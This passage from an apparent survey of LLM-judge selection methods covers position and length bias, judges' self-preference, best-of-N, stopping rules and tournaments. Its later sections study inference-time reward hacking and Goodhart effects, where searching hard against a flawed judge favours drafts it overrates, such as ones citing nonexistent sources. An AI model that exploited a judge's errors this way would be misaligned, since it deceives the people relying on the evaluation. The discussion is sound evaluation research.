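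Ranking several drafts in a single call would save work, but the order of two drafts can depend on which others are in the list. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama judges to rank three answers, then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, more often when the replaced answer came first.

### Longer drafts and the judge's own drafts

Output length seriously biased earlier judges. Xu and colleagues compared a GPT-4-Turbo judge's ranking of 20 models with a ranking based on human votes and found a rank correlation of 81.4%. It rose to 95.0% when they used a statistical model to remove the effect of length, which took no extra calls to the judge. Comparing every pair of models, instead of comparing each with one fixed model, took about ten times as many comparisons but raised the correlation only to 85.4%, or to 96.4% with the length correction. However,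 the human ranking was also adjusted for style, which probably makes the length correction look better than it is.

Length seems to matter much less now. In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was practically zero (0.0032 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.0007 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). This result covers ordinary differences in length, not deliberate padding. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers in a wordier, more elaborate style, about 35% of comparisons changed, but their judges date from 2024. The reviewer can guard against the problem without extra calls by giving every draft the same length limit.

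There is less evidence on whether judges favour their own outputs. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared models' judgments with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers considered their data too limited to settle the question. These figures are too old to apply to current judges.

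Self-preference matters less when every draft comes from the same model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* uses GPT-5.1 both to write and to judge, and argues that the judge has no reason to favour either answer because both are its own. This should remove most of the bias, though the judge may still favour a draft that is more typical of its style. Self-preference becomes a problem again when the charity chooses between two models and one of them is also the judge. Using a judge from a third developer instead avoids the obvious conflict without adding calls. Using both judges doubles the calls but shows where they disagree.

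### Mistakes that survive repetition

Repeating a question helps only if the judge's errors vary, and many don't. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, 31% to 40% of the verdicts that stayed the same when the outputs were swapped were wrong. This is worse than our earlier example of a judge with fixed errors on 25% of pairs, although the pairs here came from JudgeBench, which deliberately uses hard ones.

Judges also differ greatly in how often they give different verdicts on the same question. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) asked judges the same questions repeatedly and found that the least stable judge changed its verdict about 40 times as often as the most stable. Changes were most common on near-ties. Repeating an identical call to a very stable judge adds almost no information.

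Guan and Du found that repeating a question can add little accuracy. On four tasks with right and wrong answers, asking a judge five times instead of once which solution was better raised the accuracy of the final selection by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Asking once about each of five different criteria, which takes the same number of calls, raised it by a further 2.0 to 13.3 points. This supports the earlier advice to ask a more specific question.

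Changing the order between repetitions can help too. *BOSS* sets its judge to always give the same verdict on the same text, so repeated votes are useful only because it shuffles the order. With up to three votes per pair, this judging averaged 60.3% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 58.4% for choosing the most common answer from the same candidates.

A written list of criteria is therefore a better use of extra calls than repetition, but it still requires many of them. For eight drafts, Guan and Du's method needs 70 calls (seven pairings, five criteria and two orders), while approving or rejecting each draft on the same five criteria needs 40. Because each comparison contains two drafts, the judge reads a draft 140 times instead of 40. The reviewer could avoid most of these calls by starting with one order and one general question, and using the full list only for the last two or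 three drafts.

Another option is to use several different judges and call each one once. Guan and Du cite work by Verga and colleagues, who found that a panel of smaller judges from different model families can do better than one larger judge. They also warn that model judges share errors.

### One reference output for every candidate

Evaluators often make fewer comparisons by judging every candidate against the same reference output. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied how the choice of reference affects the result. They had five open-weight judges each compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then used each model's answers in turn as the reference, ranked the models by their results against it, and compared this ranking with the one from all pairs.

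Middling models made the best references, and the strongest and weakest made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst reference was o3, the strongest model. Using o3 instead of the best reference put about 16 more of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. The choice of reference mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Rank correlation with human votes differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst references, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges.

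An extreme reference wastes comparisons because most candidates get the same result against it. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't show which of the others was better. On average, a prompt separated two models 45% of the time with o3 as the reference and 61% of the time with o3 Mini, the most informative reference.

This loss greatly increases the number of prompts required. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts. That takes 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the reference and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

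A simple calculation shows the same effect for drafts from one source. If the reference is at quantile t, a comparison with it separates two random drafts only when one is better than the reference and the other is worse, which has probability 2t(1 − t). This is 50% for a reference in the middle, 24% at the quantile of 0.859 that was best for stopping, and 2% at 0.99. (The measured figure of 61% can exceed 50% because the judges also distinguished slight wins from clear ones.)

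A reference of middling quality is therefore best for ranking drafts, though a high-quality one is still better for deciding when to stop. If a reviewer wants the best of eight finished drafts, a high-quality reference may beat all of them and a low-quality one may lose to all of them. Either way, she learns nothing about their order. Even with a middling reference, she has to compare the drafts that beat it with each other.

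Cycles and near-ties also cause problems for rankings based on one reference, which assume that a draft that beats the reference is better than one that loses to it. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. They suggest comparing each new model with a few others of similar strength instead. Adding a twentieth model this way takes five opponents instead of 19, and the resulting rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from all pairs.

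Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all three pairs when there are only three candidates, because this takes no more work than comparing each candidate with a common reference. For larger groups, they suggest first trying several references on a small sample. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative references. The right reference also depends on the candidates, so a charity that starts using a better model should replace the letter it has been using as its reference.

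## Trials of complete selection procedures on model outputs

The rules for drawing outputs, judging them and stopping have to work together, so a useful test covers a whole run, from the prompt to the one chosen output. Researchers have run several such trials, all with a reward model or a model judge in place of a person.

### Stopping when the best score is high enough

Weitzman's threshold rule assumes that the overseer knows how good a source's outputs usually are. Kalayci and colleagues designed a version that learns this from the scores as they arrive. A reward of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another, so they measure each response against a benchmark for its own prompt, namely the reward that only 1% of the model's responses to that prompt would exceed. If a response has reward v and the benchmark is κ, its acceptance probability is

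2 × e^v / (e^v + e^κ), with a maximum of 1.

Without the factor of 2, this is the Bradley–Terry probability that a user prefers the response to one at the benchmark. With it, a user always accepts a response at the benchmark. The acceptance probability is 0.90 for a response 0.2 below the benchmark and 0.54 for a response 1 below it.

The procedure then works as follows:

1. Draw a minimum number of responses and score them.
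2. Raise e to the power of each reward. Take the half above the median and fit an exponential distribution to their distances from it. This needs only one number, the average distance.
3. Increase that average by a safety margin to get a generous estimate of how good the best responses can be, and reduce it by the same margin to estimate the benchmark. The margin shrinks as responses accumulate. With a permitted risk of 10%, it is 59% after 20 responses and 33% after 100.
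4. Calculate the threshold at which one more response would improve the acceptance probability by just as much as it costs.
5. Return the best response so far if it reaches the threshold. Otherwise draw another and repeat from step 2.

The generous estimate tends to make the rule draw slightly too many responses. This is sensible when few have been drawn, since stopping early also ends the learning.

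Kalayci and colleagues tested the rule on 200 prompts from two public collections, with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For each of the 1,600 combinations, they collected 960 scored responses, then replayed them in 100 random orders. At four costs per response, the rule nearly matched or beat the best fixed number of draws without being given that number in advance. To reach the same average acceptance probability as best-of-N, it needed 15% to 35% fewer responses, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. When both methods drew the same number of responses on average, the rule won more than 54% of the time in most cost settings, counting a tie as half a win.

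A simple calculation shows how much room there was for improvement. With a known distribution, a threshold rule matches the expected quantile of best-of-N with (N + 1)/2 draws on average, so it can never save more than half. If both methods go through the same long sequence and draw equally often on average, the threshold rule finds a better response than best-of-N 37% of the time, the same one 48% of the time and a worse one 15% of the time. That is a win rate of 61%. The learned rule therefore seems to achieve a fair part of the possible gain, but not all of it. (The saving isn't strictly comparable, because acceptance probability and quantile are different measures.)

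For each prompt, best-of-N received as many draws as the adaptive rule had used, so the gain also doesn't come from spending more on hard prompts. An overseer who uses one N for every prompt would probably fall further behind the adaptive rule. But the same reward model chose the responses and measured their quality, so the trial shows only that the rule finds high rewards sooner, not that people would prefer the results.

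*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes two other rules, which differ mainly in how they learn the distribution of rewards. BEACON, by Wan and colleagues, assumes that a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution and updates its estimate after each response. It stops when an index of the value of continuing falls below a fixed cost. LAND, by Oostermeijer and Jones, learns typical reward distributions from other prompts beforehand. It sets the cost so that the average number of responses meets a target, which would suit an organisation with a monthly budget.

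### Drawing in batches

Jacobson and colleagues object that drawing one response at a time is impractical on a busy service. A server with spare capacity can produce forty responses together in little more time than it takes to produce one, so halving the number of responses is not worth making the user wait for each in turn.

The reviewer's example shows how quickly waiting changes the answer. As before, a draft's value is its quantile, each draft subtracts 0.01, and she can see every quantile. Suppose each wait, whether for one draft or a whole batch, subtracts another 0.02.

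| Procedure | Net value if waiting is free | Net value if each wait subtracts 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine drafts in one batch | 0.810 | 0.790 |
| One at a time, stopping at a threshold | 0.859 | 0.755 |
| At most two batches | 0.833 | 0.806 |

Choosing outputs one at a time goes from the best procedure to the worst as the penalty for waiting increases. It scores the same as using a single batch when each wait subtracts 0.01, the same penalty as for each draft.

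The last row follows the rule that Jacobson and colleagues propose. The overseer draws a first batch and looks at the quantile u of its best response. A second batch of N responses is expected to improve on it by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

The reviewer chooses the second batch size, N, for which the expected improvement most exceeds the cost, and stops if it exceeds the cost for no N. In the example, she should first order six drafts and send the best one if its quantile is above 0.81. If its quantile is only 0.70, she should order eight more, which raise the best quantile by 0.193 on average, at a cost of 0.10.

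Their rule also uses the time the first batch took. If a server was slow a moment ago, it will probably be slow again, so the rule accepts a slightly worse response after a slow first batch than after a fast one. The rule doesn't need access to the server's internal records to do this.

In practice, u is unknown. Jacobson and colleagues start from the same exponential fit as Kalayci and colleagues, but they find that it overrates the best response of a batch, which would make the rule stop too often. They correct it with a model trained on rewards from other prompts. Because the fit uses e to the power of each reward, it also depends on the reward model's scale, so they rescale the rewards first. They measure quality by the quantile because they consider the acceptance probability less principled. The acceptance probability also depends on scale. Doubling all rewards leaves the ranking unchanged,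 but it moves a response from 0.5 to 1 below the benchmark and lowers its acceptance probability from 0.76 to 0.54.

The trial used four language models, three reward models and two sets of 100 prompts, again with 960 stored rewards per prompt. When waiting carried no penalty, the two-batch rule matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer responses. It would have needed 25.0% fewer if u had been known exactly, and a rule that draws one response at a time from a known distribution would have needed 48.75% fewer. The two-batch rule therefore loses more than half of its potential saving because the overseer has to estimate the distribution from one batch.

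The next table gives the rule's saving compared with best-of-40 at equal quality, counting both responses and waiting time. Each second of waiting counts as a number of responses. Negative figures mean that the rule's combined total was higher.

| Does a larger batch take longer? | 10 responses per second, first batch's time ignored | 10 per second, time used | 100 per second, time ignored | 100 per second, time used |
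|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Partly | −0.5% | 2.6% | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| In proportion to its size | 10.3% | 14.0% | 9.9% | 28.2% |

If the server produces all responses fully in parallel, one batch of fixed size is practically as good as the adaptive rule. The large savings occur only when bigger batches take proportionally longer. Even those savings are optimistic, because the waiting times were simulated, set to vary widely and, for this table, set so that the first batch's time predicted the second's as well as possible.

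The measure of quality in this trial is a response's quantile, which is its chance of beating a fresh draw. An overseer could therefore estimate it without a reward model, by comparing the response with fresh ones. A precise estimate would take many drafts, since even fifty would give a quantile near 0.86 a standard error of about five percentage points. The comparisons that found the best draft of the first batch don't help, because every batch has a winner, however good or bad its drafts are. Manvi and colleagues, whose 2024 method Jacobson and colleagues also describe, instead trained a model to predict the probability that its own response would win or tie against another, and kept drawing responses until that probability passed a threshold.

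By contrast, an overseer who can only compare outputs does know how long the first batch took. Suppose the reviewer has the best of five drafts, with an expected quantile of 5/6. Four more drafts would raise this to 9/10, a gain of 0.067, from which the drafts themselves would subtract 0.04. She should order them if she expects the wait to subtract less than the remaining 0.027.

### Splitting a budget between drawing and comparing

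If the overseer pays for comparisons in the same currency as candidates, she also has to decide when to stop drawing and start comparing. *BOSS* is a procedure for this decision, designed for questions with a short final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. It groups candidates that give the same answer. After each new candidate, it applies these rules:

- If at least 70% of the candidates give the same answer, and that answer leads the next by at least two, return it.
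- If the last four candidates added at most one new answer, at least two answers are in play, and the budget covers a comparison, stop drawing and start comparing.
- Otherwise, draw again if the budget allows. If it doesn't, return the most common answer.

For the comparisons, the procedure keeps up to five answers and represents each by one short solution. It repeatedly compares the two answers that could still plausibly be best and drops those clearly behind, until the tokens run out. It then chooses the answer with the highest adjusted win rate. Before every call, the procedure checks that even the longest possible reply would fit the budget.

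The researchers tested it with two Llama models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. It had the highest accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question set and budget. The following table shows averages over the four sets for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters and also served as the judge. The knockout and the league, in which each candidate is compared with several others, divide the budget in a fixed way that the researchers had tuned on separate questions.

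| Procedure | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw until the budget runs out, return the most common answer | 55.9% | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Knockout, fixed split | 54.0% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| League, fixed split | 54.6% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| BOSS | 57.1% | 60.5% | 62.5% |

The fixed comparison schemes did better than counting answers with a large budget but worse with a small one, because every comparison has to repeat the question and two solutions. BOSS used 25% of its tokens on judging at the smallest budget, 52% at the middle one and 75% at the largest. It used about the same number of tokens to draw solutions at the middle and largest budgets.

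Part of BOSS's lead comes from using more of the token allowance, since some rivals stop early. The researchers therefore also compared procedures at nearly equal average use. At about 2,500 tokens, BOSS scored 58.4% and Adaptive-Consistency, which stops drawing solutions once the answers agree, scored 58.6%. At about 3,100 tokens, BOSS scored 59.4% and a method that adjusts the length of the reasoning scored 59.1%. Neither rival compares solutions, so comparing made almost no difference at these two levels. At about 3,850 tokens, BOSS scored 60.3% and the league scored 58.9%. The league also compares solutions, so this lead shows only that BOSS used a similar budget better.

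The comparisons selected the right answer in 25.1% of cases where the most common answer was wrong but a right one was available. They replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 2.2% of cases where the most common answer was right. A version of the procedure with a fixed split between drawing answers and comparing them scored 59.3% at 4,000 tokens, so deciding when to switch added 1.2 points.

These margins call for some caution because the published rules and figures are inconsistent. Under the rules, two candidates that agree are enough to return an answer. On the easiest question set, where a single answer from the smaller model is right about 85% of the time, the first two candidates should agree on most questions. Yet only 3.5% of all runs at 4,000 tokens reportedly ended by agreement. The rule for switching also can't take effect before the fifth candidate, and 84% of runs reportedly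 switched. Drawing candidates used 1,903 tokens on average, which leaves at most about 450 for each of the five candidates in the runs that switched, but a single answer in the same test averaged 846. The researchers may have run a different procedure from the one they describe.

Even if the figures hold, the reviewer can't copy the procedure directly, because no two of her letters will be identical and she can't count how many drafts agree. She could count how many give the same amount for the grant, but agreement on one figure is weak evidence of which letter is best. She can more easily adapt the idea of watching for novelty. If the last four drafts contained nothing that earlier drafts lacked, she has some reason to stop drawing new ones and look more closely at those she has.

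### Knockouts judged by several criteria

Guan and Du draw a fixed number of solutions, usually eight, and run a knockout in which a model judge compares each pair on up to five criteria. Their trial covered competition mathematics, difficult multiple-choice questions and two chess tasks, with solutions from three models. The knockout did best in 14 of 15 combinations. The exception was legal chess moves by Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the most common answer was right 99.0% of the time and the knockout's choice was right 98.7% of the time.

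The largest differences were between methods that used criteria and methods that did not. On 150 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, GPT-5.2's most common answer was right 66.0% of the time, and the solution a reward model scored highest was right 68.0% of the time. Approving or rejecting each solution by criteria raised accuracy to 78.0%, and comparing solutions by the same criteria raised it to 82.7%. On 93 harder competition problems, accuracy was 36.6% with approving or rejecting and 39.8% with comparing, a difference that chance could explain.

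One of the chess tasks shows the effect of extra comparisons in more detail. The model had to complete the last move of a game with a legal destination square. For each of 300 problems, the researchers tried several tournament formats on the same eight solutions by GPT-5.2.

| Selection method | Pairs compared | Judge calls | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 0 | 0 | 57.3% |
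| Most common answer | 0 | 0 | 52.7% |
| Approval by criteria | 0 | 40 | 62.0% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70 | 70.0% |
| Swiss (opponents with similar records) | 12 | 120 | 70.3% |
| Knockout with two lives | 14 or 15 | 140 or 150 | 72.3% |
| All pairs, most wins | 28 | 280 | 75.7% |

At least one of the eight solutions was right on 80% of the problems, so no selection method could score higher than that. Comparing all pairs took four times as many calls as the knockout and closed more than half of the gap between the knockout's score and 80%. Five random brackets gave the knockout scores between 68.7% and 71.3%, so an unlucky draw doesn't explain its lower score.

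The knockout probably does worse than the full set of pairings because a single loss eliminates a solution, as the earlier chain-and-bracket calculations suggest. When a right solution met a wrong one, the judge preferred the right one 87.9% of the time. A single right solution among eight would therefore survive three rounds only 68% of the time, whereas in a full set of pairings it could lose once and still win overall. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available benefit, which is fair if calls are expensive. For an important letter, 210 more calls to a small model may be worth paying for.

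Their analysis of failures, with sixteen solutions per problem, shows when better selection is worthwhile. On the harder competition problems, GPT-5.2 produced no correct solution 57% of the time, and the knockout passed over a correct one only 1.1% of the time, so more comparisons could hardly have helped. On the multiple-choice questions, a correct solution was available 28% of the time, but the knockout chose one on only 15.3% of all questions, missing nearly half of those it could have gotten right.

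Guan and Du do not compare the knockout and approvals at equal total work. With the same amount of reading as the knockout, approvals could cover 28 solutions instead of eight, though this would require generating 20 more solutions. The knockout also has to run its three rounds in sequence, while all the approvals can run at once.

### Scores against comparisons on mathematical proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tests the two kinds of judgment against each other most directly, and scoring did better. The researchers had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025. Three experts graded the 464 proofs from 0 to 7. Each selection method then picked one proof per problem, and the researchers averaged the experts' grades for the picks.

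The best method had o3 score each proof separately, using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and took the median of five scores. The proofs it picked averaged 4.14, compared with 4.62 for a perfect selector and 2.48 when o3 only marked proofs right or wrong. This method did better than a knockout tournament and better than comparing all pairs at every number of candidates tested, though both comparison methods beat choosing at random.

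The number of calls that comparison takes depends on the format, although *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes comparison as needing much more computation than scoring. With 16 proofs, the scoring method takes 80 calls. If each pair needs one call, comparing all pairs takes 120 and a knockout takes 15. Scoring therefore did better than all pairs with fewer calls, but it used more than five times as many calls as the single knockout it beat. The researchers didn't test a knockout with five verdicts per pair, which would be a fairer test because it would take 75 calls.

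The information given to the judge probably mattered more than the format, and the researchers explain the result the same way. When o3 scored proofs without the reference solution and the marking scheme, its picks were significantly worse. In a separate test on other proofs, lacking both made it overrate weak proofs (graded 0 to 2) by 1.7 points on average. Such errors harm selection because a weak proof with an inflated score can beat a good one. A language model derived the marking schemes from human solutions.

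A reviewer can use the charity's accounts to write a similar list for a donor's letter. Scoring each draft against that list is likely to work better than asking which draft is better in general. The study doesn't show what would happen if a judge used the same list to compare drafts.

### New candidates in a running tournament

Google's AI co-scientist, described by Gottweis and colleagues in 2025, comes closest to judging outputs by comparison as they arrive. Its cooperating language-model agents propose and refine research hypotheses, and one agent runs a continuous tournament among them. Each new hypothesis enters with a rating of 1,200, which rises with every win and falls with every loss. The agent compares leading hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns, and lower-ranked ones through a single short comparison. It prioritizes matches involving new and high-ranked hypotheses,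 and tends to pair similar ones.

The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, so a newcomer with 1,200 points should beat a leader with 1,600 about 9% of the time. Under an update rule common in chess, with steps of up to 32 points, the newcomer would have to beat that leader nine times in a row to overtake it, whereas in a simple chain one win is enough. The running tournament therefore protects a good candidate from a single wrong verdict, much like the lopsided rule for replacing a champion. However, an excellent hypothesis that arrives shortly before the end may not play enough matches to reach the top, so there is good reason to let new arrivals play first.

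Evidence for the tournament itself is limited. On a set of difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. For open research goals, the best ratings rose as the system used more computation, but the system's own judge assigned those ratings. Gottweis and colleagues didn't compare the tournament with a plain champion chain or a knockout using the same amount of computation, so their results can't show whether keeping ratings is worth the extra matches.

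### How close these trials come to comparing one at a time

None of the controlled trials follows the reviewer's procedure, in which she compares each new draft with the champion before deciding whether to ask for another.

| Trial | How candidates arrive | What the judge provides | When drawing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalayci and colleagues | One at a time | A score for each | When the best score passes a learned threshold |
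| Jacobson and colleagues | In one or two batches | A score for each | After the first batch, or after the second |
| *BOSS* | One at a time | Comparisons, but only after drawing ends | When answers agree or stop changing, or tokens run short |
| Guan and Du | All at once | Comparisons | At a fixed number |
| Proof study | All at once | Scores or comparisons | At a fixed number |
| AI co-scientist | Throughout the run | Comparisons | When the computation allotted to the run is spent |

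The AI co-scientist compares new outputs with old ones, but it keeps a ranking instead of a champion. The other trials are evidence by analogy. The first two show how much an overseer with scores saves by stopping early. An overseer without scores can't expect the same savings unless she has a reference output. The tournaments show how well a judge picks from a complete set of outputs. Sandan and colleagues' knockout is a more distant analogy, because they measured how closely a judge's grades matched experts' grades, not whether the best answer won.

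No one can rank all these procedures at equal total resource use either, because the trials measure it differently. Kalayci and colleagues count responses, Jacobson and colleagues add waiting time, and Guan and Du count calls to the judge. The first two trials leave out the work of scoring, which is reasonable for a small reward model but would be unreasonable for a person. Only the tests of BOSS combine generating and judging responses in one total. When those totals were nearly equal, BOSS's accuracy was between 0.2 points lower and 0.3 points higher than that of methods that make no comparisons.

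The missing trial would take little compute, because the sets of 960 responses per prompt are already stored. A researcher could reveal each set in random order, have a model judge compare each new response with the champion in both orders, stop after nine responses, and look up the winner's rank in the full set. For 200 prompts, this would take 3,200 judge calls. The researcher could also draw reference outputs from these sets, using the reward model to determine their quantiles, and test whether stopping at the first response that beats a reference works as well with a fallible judge as it does in theory.

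## What happens when many candidates are selected against a judge that makes mistakes

A judge's mistakes do more harm in a long search than in a short one. Each new draft may be excellent, but it also gives the judge another chance to overrate something ordinary. The search therefore selects drafts partly for their quality and partly for how much the judge overrates them.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

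Suppose the quality of a model's drafts is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge prefers the draft with the higher total of quality plus an error. The errors are also normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and are independent of quality. Each draft's error is the same in every comparison, so repeating a comparison doesn't help. This judge picks the better draft in 75% of random pairs, like the judge in many of the earlier examples.

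The totals of quality and error have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's total averages 1.77 × √2, or 2.50, above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of this on average. The winner's true quality therefore averages 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge. A perfect judge would need only about six drafts to reach an average of 1.25.

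*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares selection by an error-prone judge to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. If the judge's errors have standard deviation s, the selected candidate's quality is 1.77/√(1 + s²). This is 1.25 when s = 1, rises to 1.58 when s = 0.5, and falls to 0.79 when s = 2.

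If judging errors are normally distributed, more drafts still help. The overseer gets 71% of the improvement that a perfect judge would give her, however many drafts she compares. She will overestimate the quality of the draft she picks, but a longer search is worthwhile unless drafts are expensive.

### When rare, large errors cancel the gain

Now suppose a judge ranks 99% of drafts perfectly but overrates the other 1%, which we'll call flukes. Flukes are of average quality, but the judge prefers them to every ordinary draft, perhaps because they cite an impressive source that doesn't exist. This judge picks the better draft in about 99% of random pairs. The table gives the winner's expected quantile with each judge.

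| Number of drafts | Normal errors, right on 75% of pairs | Rare flukes, right on 99% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The more accurate judge is better for choosing among 16 drafts but almost useless for 400, because a set that large almost certainly includes at least one weak draft that the judge mistakenly ranks above better ones. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will do in a long search, which depends on the drafts it ranks highest.

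Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider candidates whose judged score, quality plus error, exceeds a threshold, and study how their average quality changes as the threshold rises. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of the accepted candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. An extreme score could come from an excellent draft with a little luck or an ordinary draft with one enormous error, and when errors are heavy-tailed in this way, the ordinary draft is far more likely. If the errors have a very light tail, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

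Both results assume that error and quality are independent, and the reassuring one depends heavily on this. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The judge scores candidates more than one standard deviation from the mean exactly, but its errors about the rest are normally distributed with standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet a very high score usually belongs to a middling candidate. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the candidates that pass should tend to 1, rather than to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because middling candidates near the upper end need a smaller error to pass. Either way, average quality stays bounded, so light tails alone don't make a long search safe.

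Real errors are hard to observe, so Kwa and colleagues examined the scores instead. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, the scores from Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, looked roughly normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring text raised the score only from about 0.33 to 2.24, and the string it found was too improbable to ever appear among ordinary drafts. These results suggest that Starling's errors are light-tailed. They don't rule out a link between error and quality, which Kwa and colleagues consider the likely reason strong selection has made outputs worse in other experiments.

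### Stopping when the judge is impressed

When the judge makes mistakes, a user who sends the first draft that beats a reference output tends to send one the judge overrates. The rule still works well if the errors are normally distributed. If the reference is high enough that she draws 16 drafts on average, the draft she sends has a quality of 1.39, and the judge overrates it by 1.39. Both figures are 1.25 if she always draws 16 drafts and sends the one the judge prefers.

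Flukes are more troublesome because every fluke ends the search at once, so her chance of sending one is exactly 1% times the average number of drafts she draws. If she instead always draws N drafts, the chance is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is slightly lower than 1% times N. More importantly, a fixed N limits the chance in advance, while a reference limits it only if ordinary drafts can beat the reference often enough.

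| Rule | Average number of drafts | Chance of sending a fluke | Expected quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always draw nine | 9 | 9% | 0.865 |
| Reference at quantile 0.859 | 6.7 | 7% | 0.901 |
| Reference at 0.95 | 17 | 17% | 0.895 |
| Reference at 0.99 | 50 | 50% | 0.746 |
| Reference no ordinary draft can beat | 100 | 100% | 0.500 |
| The same, but stop after 20 and send the best | 18 | 18% | 0.870 |

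The reference at 0.859, which was best for an overseer with an exact judge, is still the best rule in the table. The fifth row shows the main danger. If the charity's reviewer reuses last year's best letter as the reference for a much harder question, she will keep asking for drafts until the judge wrongly prefers one to the reference, and then send it. The limit of twenty drafts, suggested earlier for other reasons, prevents most of this. The same caution applies to rules that stop when a draft gets a high score.

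An overseer who only compares her own drafts with one another avoids this problem, because a winning streak gives her no reason to stop or continue.

### Two verdicts on best-of-N

Researchers disagree about how well best-of-N works when the judge is imperfect. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by expected true reward. They assume that the reward model's average squared error is ε² on responses drawn from the language model, and that the language model produces good responses often enough for sampling to find them, which they call coverage.

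Best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as it was before selection. The average squared error on the winners is therefore at most Nε², so the average error is at most √N × ε. As N grows, the possible loss from the reward model's errors grows, while the loss from not having found a good response shrinks. Huang and colleagues prove that the growing loss does occur in some cases. They also prove that even with the best N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), while a better method would achieve order ε. If ε is 0.001, that is a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants and the effect of coverage.

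Huang and colleagues' own method draws many responses and picks one at random, giving more weight to those that score further above a cut-off. Unlike best-of-N, it has a performance guarantee that doesn't weaken as N grows. They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 responses per problem. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with taking a single response.

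| Reward model | Best-of-N | Huang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing among thousands of responses gave worse answers than no selection. Best-of-N did as well as the new method with the two strongest reward models. The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its cut-off but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They point out that their theory predicts a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

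Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate, which is how often the selected response beats a fresh response from the same model. They measure the reward model's error as the share of random pairs it ranks incorrectly. The loss from these errors is at most roughly proportional to N times that share. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any method can achieve. Huang and colleagues' method can do far worse on win rate.

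These results are compatible, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge, because they rest on different assumptions about the judge and different definitions of success. The earlier paper's bad cases for best-of-N involve rare responses with very high true reward. Missing one greatly lowers the expected reward but hardly changes the win rate. Both papers also find that best-of-N can fail when N is too large, so neither supports drawing as many candidates as the budget allows.

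For the charity, win rate is a sensible measure when the drafts differ mainly in style. But it counts a letter that misstates the grant as one lost comparison, the same as a letter that is slightly dull. Expected reward is therefore the better measure when drafts might contain serious errors, even though the reviewer can't measure it by comparing drafts.

### Where more candidates begin to do harm

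Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established the usual way to study this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, so they knew the "true" reward of every output. They then trained other reward models on its judgments and selected outputs that these models scored highly. As selection became stronger, the true reward first rose and then fell. With 90,000 training examples, the curve changed smoothly with the size of the trained reward model, so they could predict the height of the peak.

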